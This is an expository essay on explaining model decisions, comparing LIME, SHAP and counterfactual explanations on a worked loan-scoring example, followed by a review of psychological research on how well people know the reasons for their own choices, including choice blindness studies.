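Most methods for explaining a single output run the model on other inputs and compare the results, which is possible even for someone who cannot read the model. A separate program produces an account of one decision, called a post-hoc explanation, without changing the model. The program may fit a simpler model to the original's behaviour on inputs similar to one applicant's, divide her score among her features, or search for a change that would have reversed the decision. The loan formula is a good test of all three approaches because anyone can work out what it does and compare that with the explanation.

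### Fitting a simpler model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The program makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph. It runs the original model on each copy and gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the case. Then it fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results and presents the coefficients as the explanation. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

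Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f(z) is the original model's output for copy z, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity that keeps the explanation short.

The loan model has only four possible inputs, so the program can try them all. If it weights them equally, the coefficient for a default is the average score with one minus the average score without one, (0.6 + 0.2)/2 − (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = −0.45. The same calculation for a recent move gives (0.8 + 0.2)/2 − (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = −0.25. The fitted model is

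g = 0.975 − 0.45D − 0.25M,

which predicts 0.275 for the applicant, while the bank's model gives her 0.2. The two differ because the bank's formula takes off an extra 0.3 when someone has both a default and a move, and a model that only adds up separate effects cannot represent this. The fitting procedure spreads the error evenly, so g is wrong by 0.075, a quarter of 0.3, in all four cases. From the two coefficients, the applicant would not learn that a default and a move are much worse together than apart.

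Similar cases should also count for more, which equal weights don't allow. If the program halves a copy's weight for each feature that differs from her file, the coefficients become −0.50 and −0.30, and the prediction for her improves to 0.233. If it shrinks the weights of the differing copies much further, the coefficients approach −0.60 and −0.40, whose sizes are exactly what she would gain by removing each feature alone. But the fitted model then gives people with neither feature a score of about 1.2, which is impossible for a repayment rate. The bank has to decide how local the explanation should be, and its choice changes the numbers the applicant sees.

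Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and telling the user. They also used LIME to find a flaw that a classifier's accuracy had not revealed. The classifier sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94 per cent of unseen messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

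### Dividing the score among the features

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and credit each with the change in winnings when they join. A member's share is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to models, with features as the team members and the model's output as the winnings. Their method, SHAP, gives feature i the share

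φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The loan model cannot run with a feature missing, so the program has to fill in a value. A simple choice is to use the values of a comparison applicant. Suppose that applicant has neither a default nor a move, and has a score of 0.9. If the program adds the applicant's default first, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and adding her move lowers it by another 0.4. If it adds the move first, the score falls by 0.1, and adding the default lowers it by another 0.6. Averaging the two orders gives −0.45 for the default and −0.25 for the move. This divides equally between them the extra 0.3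 that the score falls when both are present, beyond the sum of their separate effects.

These match the coefficients from LIME with equal weights, but the Shapley shares add up to exactly −0.7, the change from 0.9 to 0.2. Lundberg and Lee proved that a particular choice of weights makes a LIME-style regression produce Shapley values. Those weights force the simple model to agree with the original for both the applicant and the comparison.

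They also proved that no other additive method has all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the comparison's score plus the shares equals the output being explained. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets no share. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its share doesn't fall. This is a good reason to use Shapley's division once someone has decided what v(S) means. The theorem doesn't determine which meaning to choose, and the applicant's shares vary greatly with that choice.

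| Comparison | Its score | Share for default | Share for move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Someone with a default only | 0.6 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Someone with a move only | 0.8 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Average over the 1,000 past borrowers | 0.79 | −0.375 | −0.215 |

Every row is correct. If the applicant asks why she did worse than her neighbour, who has not moved, the default gets no share because both have the same one. If she asks why she did worse than someone with a clean record, the default is the larger factor. If a letter said only "SHAP found that your default mattered most", the statement would have no definite meaning because it leaves out the comparison.

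Comparing with all past borrowers still leaves a choice about how to handle a missing feature. The last row fills it in from a borrower drawn at random, which ignores the tendency of defaults and moves to go together. Half of past defaulters had recently moved, compared with one in eight of the others. Lundberg and Lee's definition instead takes the average score among people who share the known features. That average is 0.4 for defaulters and 0.5 for recent movers, the same two frequencies that created the reference class problem. The shares are then −0.345 for the default and −0.245 for the move. Both methods divide the same total of −0.59, and software often uses the random draw because it is easier to calculate.

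The choice of comparison can also change the main reason for a refusal in more realistic models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53 per cent of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When they compared the applicant with a broad group of people who had only just passed, the missed payment was the largest factor. They then kept the model and the applicant's file the same, but compared the applicant with people who had only just passed and had more similar payment histories. These people used 27 per cent of their credit on average, and credit use became the largest factor.

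Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish a feature's contribution to the score from the information it adds about default. For example, if two entries in a file record the same missed payment, a model could subtract points for both, even though the bank learns nothing new from the second. Because SHAP describes the model and not the borrower, it would report both deductions.

### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

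Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a different kind of explanation in 2017. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision, such as "You would have got the loan if you had not recently moved." To find one, a program looks for an altered file x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the applicant's real file, y is the score she needs, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program raises λ until the score for x′ is close enough to y. Wachter and her co-authors suggested scaling each change by how much the feature usually varies, so that a small change in income in pounds doesn't look bigger than a large change in years of employment.

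For the loan applicant, removing the default gives a score of 0.8 and removing the move gives 0.6. Both lead to approval and both change one feature, so the search finds two equally short explanations with different causes. As written, the formula also penalises scores above the 0.5 cut-off, so a program that followed it exactly would choose the move, because 0.6 is closer to 0.5 than 0.8 is. That is a poor reason to tell her about the move instead of the default, and the bank could avoid it by penalising only scores below the cut-off.

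If the bank gives her only one of the two explanations, she may conclude that the other fact did not count against her. With both, she would know that either change alone was enough. She could not learn this from the LIME coefficients or from any single row of SHAP shares. But a model with 43 features might have thousands of such explanations, and someone must choose which to show. Common rules are to prefer the fewest changes, or to consider only features that people can alter.

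Counterfactual explanations also depend on the cut-off. If the bank raised it to 0.65, removing the move would no longer be enough for approval, and only the explanation about the default would remain. The LIME and SHAP attributions would stay the same at that cut-off, and also if the bank lowered it to 0.1 and approved her, because they explain her score, not the bank's decision.

### When methods disagree

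People who use these methods often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it.

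Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes slightly. On records of American defendants with seven features each, they compared how every pair of methods ranked the features for a neural network's predictions. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more about text. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of about 0.9, but two of the gradient methods ranked individual pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

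In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) partly defend the methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They argue that the methods often compute different quantities, so asking which answer is correct usually makes no sense. The loan applicant's default, for example, has a share of −0.45 against one comparison and 0 against another, and both are correct. The authors propose that anyone reporting an attribution also report the assumptions behind it, and they supply a ten-item checklist. This is sensible and explains why the methods disagree, but it doesn't help a practitioner who doesn't know which quantity answers her question.

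*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to how a method fills in absent features and treats interactions, and looks for regions of the input in which explanations agree. The loan model has two such regions, people with a default and people without one, because a recent move counts equally against everyone in the same group. Within either group, LIME and SHAP would give a move the same effect relative to someone who hadn't moved. A bank could therefore avoid much of the disagreement by telling the applicant how much a move counts against someone with a default, instead of quoting an average across people with and without one.

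Tests of which explanation is more faithful can also conflict, so they may not settle disagreements between explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined three published tests. The first keeps only the features an explanation picks out and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The second deletes those features and checks whether the prediction weakens. The third changes the input in various ways and compares the change in score with the change the explanation predicts. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests will, in some cases, rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

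Even one test can favor either SHAP or LIME, depending on which changes it makes. In the applicant's case, the SHAP shares are −0.45 and −0.25, and the very local LIME coefficients are −0.60 and −0.40. If the test removes one feature at a time, her score rises by 0.6 or 0.4, so the LIME coefficients are exactly right and the SHAP shares are each off by 0.15. If it removes both features together, her score rises by 0.7, which is exactly the rise the SHAP shares add up to, while the LIME coefficients add up to a rise of 1.0.

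Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately reflects the model" leaves several choices open, and that people have to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. For example, the test that removes one feature at a time is relevant to an applicant who wants to know whether waiting a year would help. Shanklin and colleagues applied this approach to a US bank's proposed procedure for picking the reasons in refusal letters, and found that the setting supported some of the bank's choices and left others unresolved.

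### Explanations that change when the decision does not

A single method can also give different numbers for the same person from one run to the next. With 43 features, Shapley's formula sums over more than four trillion sets S for each feature, so programs usually use a random sample of them. LIME creates its altered copies at random.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this randomness and compared it with the effect of changing the input. Patel trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. With three bands, this changed ages by about six years on average. Depending on the bands, the prediction changed for 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of the 120 people tested. For 45 to 94 per cent, the prediction stayed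 the same but the SHAP share for age changed by more than rerunning the program would normally explain.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the model was given a different age. Its score could therefore change without crossing the cut-off, and a faithful explanation should then change too. The order of the features barely changed, and the top three usually stayed the same. LIME's numbers for age exceeded its run-to-run variation in only two of the six conditions, but mainly because that variation was so large. When Patel reran both methods on unchanged data, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. The result is a bigger problem for people who quote exact shares than for people who list the main factors.

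Methods can rank differently on different tests of stability. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared LIME, the sampling version of SHAP, and feature ablation, which removes features and records how the output changes. SHAP was the least robust overall, but its worst cases were less extreme than those of feature ablation.

Retraining the model can affect explanations more seriously. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, simulated 10,000 loan applications with eight features, five of which were correlated kinds of income such as salary, bonus and overtime. They trained 25 models that differed only in their random settings, then used SHAP to find the top reason for each refusal. For 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason differed between models. The most common swap was between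 salary and bonus.

They also prove that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. If one model relies more on salary and an equally good one relies more on bonus, a faithful ranking has to change when the bank replaces one model with the other. A method can avoid this only by misdescribing a model or by declaring a tie between the two features.

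So this instability comes from predictive multiplicity, and SHAP may be describing each model correctly. The instability also requires features that are both correlated and similarly important. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, because one feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important. But in 52 of 77 public datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than a tenth of retrained models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that attributions can also differ because of model type, even when the models' predictions agree.

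Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models, which made every applicant's top reason stable in their simulation. This works well for a bank that also averages the models' scores to make its decisions. But if a bank refused an applicant based on a single model, the top reason from the average may be a factor that this model hardly used.

### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

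Some explanations barely depend on the model they are meant to explain. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for an image classifier's answer. They checked whether the maps changed when they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, and when they trained it on images with shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, a popular method, produced similar maps even for randomised networks. Its maps outlined the objects in the picture, as an edge detector would, and viewers could easily mistake these outlines for evidence of what the classifier had learned. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, for example by building a biased model whose explanations look harmless.

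An attribution can pass the sanity checks by depending on the model and still fail to answer the reader's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the comparison group. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on that feature's effect.

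A feature's share of a score does not show how changing the feature would change the score. Suppose a model uses only savings and gives an applicant 0.4, while the comparison group averages 0.6. Completeness requires the share for her savings to be −0.2. She might conclude that saving more would raise her score, but the share would also be −0.2 if saving more than she does now would lower it, provided that the comparison group still averaged 0.6.

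Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take any two ways that a model might behave near a case as one feature changes. If the engineer could have ended up with a sufficiently wide range of models, then there are two models, one with each behaviour, that give the feature exactly the same share. Someone who uses only that share to guess which behaviour the model has can't do better than chance across all such models. In terms of error rates,

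specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the rate of correct alarms and specificity is the rate of correct all-clears. Ignoring the explanation and guessing at random also gives a specificity of 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem assumes features with many possible values, so it doesn't directly cover the yes/no features in the loan model. But in that model too, a feature with a share of 0 can make a difference. When the applicant is compared with the neighbour who has only a default, her default gets a share of 0, yet removing it would raise her score from 0.2 to 0.8.

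The theorem limits what people can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. It concerns the worst case over many possible models, which real training might never produce. Later papers sometimes overstate the result. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP satisfies both.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with 10 neural networks for each. They asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether small changes in the feature affected the output much. They found the true answers by running each network on 20 nearby inputs, then tried to infer those answers from the attributions. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data,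 but none of the methods clearly beat chance on images.

The proposed remedy is to decide on the question first and then run the model enough times to answer it. For a model with 10 features whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a 5 per cent change in the features could move the output by more than 1 per cent. The test would detect such a change over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For the loan applicant, three extra runs would answer every question about the model's behaviour. The search for a counterfactual explanation works in a similar way, and its answers are easier to trust because they can be checked. A clerk can run the applicant's file again with M set to 0 to check that she would have got the loan without the move.

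### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that if an explanation matched a model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. A simple model that agrees with a black box 90 per cent of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether hers is one of them. An interpretable model also makes it easier to find mistakes in the data. If a clerk has wrongly recorded a recent move, an applicant with a points table can see how much the mistake changed her score.

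Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They would have domain experts verify a system's predictions instead of asking for explanations meant to build users' trust, but they accept that explanation tools can help engineers debug.

The argument from perfect agreement is convincing about explanations of everything a model does, but weaker against narrow claims. "You would have got the loan without the recent move" is completely true of the bank's model, and would still be true if the model were a neural network that gave the same four scores. However, an applicant cannot tell from that sentence how much the bank has left out.

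Rudin's proposal would have a serious drawback if readable models made many more mistakes. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP partly because "the highest accuracy for large modern datasets is often achieved by complex models". Rudin replied that for tables of meaningful features, such as age or past defaults, there is often little or no difference in accuracy. One of her examples was a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She also argued more generally that if a dataset allows many equally accurate models, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

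In a well-known 2015 example, Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and some effects for pairs of features. It was about as accurate as methods that were much harder to read. Doctors could see from the model that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. This pattern arose because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous, but the doctors could edit the curve to remove it. A black box trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

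Such examples show only that choosing a readable model doesn't always reduce accuracy, and readable models also differ in accuracy. Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, used six small datasets to compare several readable models with plain English rules that language models had written and then revised after seeing their mistakes. The written rules were more accurate on five datasets. The exception was a set of German credit records, where the best model was right 71 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for always predicting the more common outcome. Baker didn't test any black-box models, so the results don't show what a lender would lose by avoiding them, but they do suggest that language models can help people write readable models.

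The choice is harder for images and text, because a single pixel or letter means almost nothing, so a points table has nothing useful to add up. Rudin and her colleagues built an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of stored examples. It was at most a few percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. A viewer can see which stored beak the classifier matched to the new one, but a neural network still calculates the similarity in a way that is hard to understand.

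In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) agrees with Rudin's criticisms but thinks her remedy no longer suffices, since no decision tree can do what language models do. He proposes letting a language model read the documents while a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities that experts can inspect, does the reasoning. At the bank, a language model might read an applicant's letters and fill in D and M, and the formula would then calculate her score. The calculation would be clear, but the reading would remain opaque. If the language model mistook a holiday address for a new home, someone with a default would score 0.2 instead of 0.6. Leonelli considers this step from language to defined variables the central unsolved problem.

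Another option is to build language models that are interpretable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions and does nothing to tie the concepts in an explanation to the calculation that produces the answer. Its approach is to train models so that the two are connected.

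Defenders of post-hoc methods can point out that readable models also have limits. Ribeiro and colleagues note that people can't understand a linear model with thousands of relevant features, even though they can inspect each weight. Making a model readable also doesn't remove predictive multiplicity. Engineers can apply LIME to any model a bank already uses, and LIME exposed the flaw in the message classifier without anyone having to replace it.

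The loan formula is about as readable as a model can be, but it still produced five different pairs of SHAP shares and two equally short counterfactual explanations. A bank that followed Rudin's advice could give the applicant the full table of four scores, which would let her answer all of these questions herself. But if its refusal letter had room for only one reason, the bank would still have to choose between the default and the move.

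## How well people know why they and others decide

A bank needs a separate program to explain its model's score, but a loan officer can tell an applicant why he refused her, and most people would assume that he knows the reason. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1970s, mostly by changing something that affects people's choices and checking whether they mention it when they explain those choices.

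### Influences that people fail to report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the best-known evidence that people can be wrong about why they made a choice. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when an interviewer asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no.

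In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to say Tide. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the word pairs might have influenced them, about a third agreed. But for some words no students reported an influence, and for others far more reported one than had probably been influenced.

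People also reported influences that had not occurred. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the emotional impact.

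Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a decision by judging which causes would plausibly lead to one like it, not by remembering how they reached it. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only be giving a common reason for enjoying parties. On this theory, people's reports are correct when the real cause is also obvious, and a stranger with similar beliefs about causes should explain the decision just as accurately.

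Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested how well people know what affects their judgments. Participants read a file on a woman applying for a counselling job, rated her, and then estimated how each fact had affected their ratings. Versions of the file differed in five ways, such as whether she had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The researchers worked out the real effects by comparing the ratings of people who had read different versions. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects. For ratings of how likable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. People who had never seen the file, and guessed how such facts would affect a rating, gave much the same answers and were about as accurate.

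This is a clever test, but each correlation rests on group averages for only five facts, so one unusual fact could change it a lot. Averages also can't show whether particular people knew their own reasons. The word-pair study has the same weakness. If a cue raises the share who say Tide from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those who say it would have done so without the cue, and "my mother uses Tide" may be the true explanation for them. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

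Other critics question whether the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. In a 2014 review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that position probably affected the choice only indirectly. Shoppers who look at the stockings from left to right and switch to a later pair whenever it seems at least as good will often end up with the last one. The immediate cause of their choice is then a judgement about quality, which is what the shoppers reported. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

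These objections may show that the shoppers were honest, and even that what they said was true, but their explanations were still incomplete. Many of them would have chosen a different pair if the researchers had swapped the ends of the row, and they denied this. Similarly, an applicant's accent could make a loan officer take her past default more seriously. He could truthfully report that the default worried him without knowing that it would have worried him less if she had spoken with a different accent.

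### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individual explanations that had to be false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked the person to explain the choice.

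People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, or at most 26 per cent if we count those who later said they had noticed something. They noticed no more swaps when the two faces looked very different than when they looked alike. Independent raters found that explanations of the swapped photographs were as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had really chosen, such as by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

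Johansson and his co-authors called the effect choice blindness. If the people who praised the wrong face were sincere, they were confabulating, which means giving a sincere but false account of their own reasons. Johansson and his co-authors raise the possibility that people's ordinary explanations are confabulated too, since the two kinds of explanation look similar. But the similarity shows only that a listener can't tell them apart. Someone holding the wrong photograph has been misled about what she chose and may have to work out her reasons from the picture, while someone holding the right one may remember her reasons.

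Later experiments found the same effect with other choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, and had them sample their supposed choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they detected no more than half. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 107 of 264 changes to ratings they had given.

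Defending a choice they did not make can also change what people think. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people in Sweden rate their agreement with 12 political proposals on a tablet. The software then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and an experimenter went over four answers with them, including those two. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the other half also had to argue for them. Participants accepted 52 per cent of the altered answers as their own.

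The participants rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. In the first survey, their views on altered proposals had moved about 13 points further towards the false answer, on a 100-point scale, than their views on unaltered ones had shifted. A week later, the difference was about 5 points. The difference was larger for altered answers that people had accepted. After a few minutes, 73 per cent of these had moved to the other side of the scale, and 41 per cent were there after a week, compared with 12 per cent of unaltered answers. The figures for accepted answers should be treated with some caution, because people tended to accept changes to views they had held less confidently.

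People who argued for an altered answer moved further than those who only confirmed it, and Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. But the effect of swapping a choice does not always last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that preferences for rejected options increased within seconds of a swap, but Strandberg and colleagues note that this increase had disappeared a week later.

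A loan officer who invents a reason for a refusal could therefore come to believe in it and apply it to the next applicant. The reason would be a false account of his first decision and a true account of his second. (The philosopher Uwe Peters sees an advantage in something similar, since people often try to live up to the reasons they have given.)

### Did people really fail to notice?

In most of these experiments, a swap counts as undetected if the person doesn't mention it. But people may notice and keep quiet because they think they made a mistake or don't want to accuse the experimenter of a trick. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which in eight trials showed them a photograph they hadn't chosen. Participants looked at it for five seconds while a camera measured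 their pupils, which widen when people are surprised, and then explained their choice.

Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and gave them a sheet with all the pairs. They picked out 84 per cent of the swapped ones, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they had not mentioned. Of the ten people who had reported nothing during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of it.

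The first swap is the best comparison with the earlier experiments, because nobody yet had a reason to be suspicious. Only 10 of the 41 people (24 per cent) reported it, compared with 13 per cent of swaps noticed at the time in the original study, but 31 identified it afterwards. Some of them may have worked it out later, once they had seen more swaps or learned about the trick. Wider pupils might also reflect a mismatch that the brain registered without the person being aware of it. Still, 30 people described the changed selections before the researchers told them anything, so many of them must have noticed at the time.

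Grassi's experiment makes the low detection rates in earlier studies much less convincing as a measure of ignorance. Fear of embarrassment is a weaker explanation for Strandberg's results, because the tablet had a button for changing an answer and the experimenter pointed it out to anyone who hesitated. The lasting change in attitudes doesn't settle the matter, though, because older experiments have shown that people can shift towards a position after arguing for it, even when they know they didn't hold it before.

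Eight of the ten people who reported nothing said that they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. If they knew that it was the wrong one, they were knowingly making up reasons because the situation seemed to call for them, rather than confabulating. The findings of Grassi and colleagues therefore give some reassurance that people know what they chose, but less that they will say so. A loan officer might do the same when his manager asks him to explain a refusal that he doesn't remember making.

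The way an interviewer asks may also matter. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces but added a guided interview that helped people recall, step by step, how they had made a choice. People who had the interview detected about 80 per cent of the swaps, while those who did not detected about a third. Nisbett and Wilson had claimed only that people's ordinary answers, given seconds or minutes after a decision, are unreliable, and accepted that training or careful attention might improve them.

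### Comparing people's reports with their choices

All of these experiments used a trick or a hidden influence to look for mistakes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how accurately people can describe ordinary choices. Its five studies had 1,144 participants in total, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers.

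Each person who made choices went through 100 pairs of options. In two studies these were homes to rent, and in a third they were films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers then estimated attribute weights, which are how much each attribute counted in a person's choices. In the standard model, the value of an option is

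V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is the option's score on an attribute and each w is that attribute's weight. The person tends to choose the option with the higher value. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen a weight of 0.20 and everything else a weight of 0. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.695 to her, and one that scores 0.4 and 0.8 is worth 0.46, so she should choose the larger home. Researchers work in the opposite direction. They see only the choices, and search for the weights that best predict them.

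After the last choice, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine weights fitted to the choices. They also asked how people had combined the attributes. Only about 40 per cent used the full calculation above. The others simplified it in one or more of three ways: using a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they used, or considering which option was better on each attribute but not by how much.

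| Study | People | Average correlation for weights | Same, without people who used one attribute | Fully correct about method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

The correlations are high, but about half the people in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, and they get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The fourth column excludes these people, and its correlations are only slightly lower. The results were also similar when the researchers ignored attributes that people said they had given almost no weight, so participants were not scoring well merely by knowing what they had disregarded.

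Someone who overstated every weight by the same proportion would still get a correlation of 1, so Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

People knew much less about their method. Random guessing would have been fully correct about 17 per cent of the time. People did two to three times better than that, but at least half got some part of their method wrong. A loan officer with the same abilities could tell an applicant fairly accurately that her default counted for more than her income, but less reliably whether he had weighed the two against each other or stopped reading at the default.

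The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. They had apparently become too pessimistic about this kind of self-knowledge. Their average prediction for the method, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.

### Whether accurate reports come from introspection

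A report counts as introspection only if it is accurate because the person's own processing caused it. Someone could also report accurately by noticing that she keeps choosing large homes and inferring that size matters to her, as anyone watching could. To test whether participants had relied on such inference, Morris and colleagues showed each observer all the choices that one earlier participant had made, and asked for that person's weights and method. They paid observers more for accurate answers, but had not offered the original participants this reward.

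The participants still did better. For homes, their average correlation was 0.80, compared with about 0.63 for observers. For films, it was 0.57, compared with about 0.32. Participants were also more likely to identify their whole method correctly. These results contradict the prediction that strangers should do just as well. The test was also harder to pass than the one with the job applicant, in which observers saw only brief descriptions and no actual decisions.

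Participants might have had private information other than introspection, such as memories of choosing a real home. But those with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the participant in age, race and other characteristics did no better than those who did not. Morris and colleagues regard introspection as the most plausible explanation, without claiming to have proved it. (Other researchers have since applied the same method to language models.)

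Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Neither reasoning ability, nor how insightful people considered themselves, nor any other measure the researchers collected explained much of the difference. Some of the variation is probably noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine numbers. But an applicant can't assume that a loan officer knows the reasons for his own decision just because people do on average, or because the officer feels sure of them.

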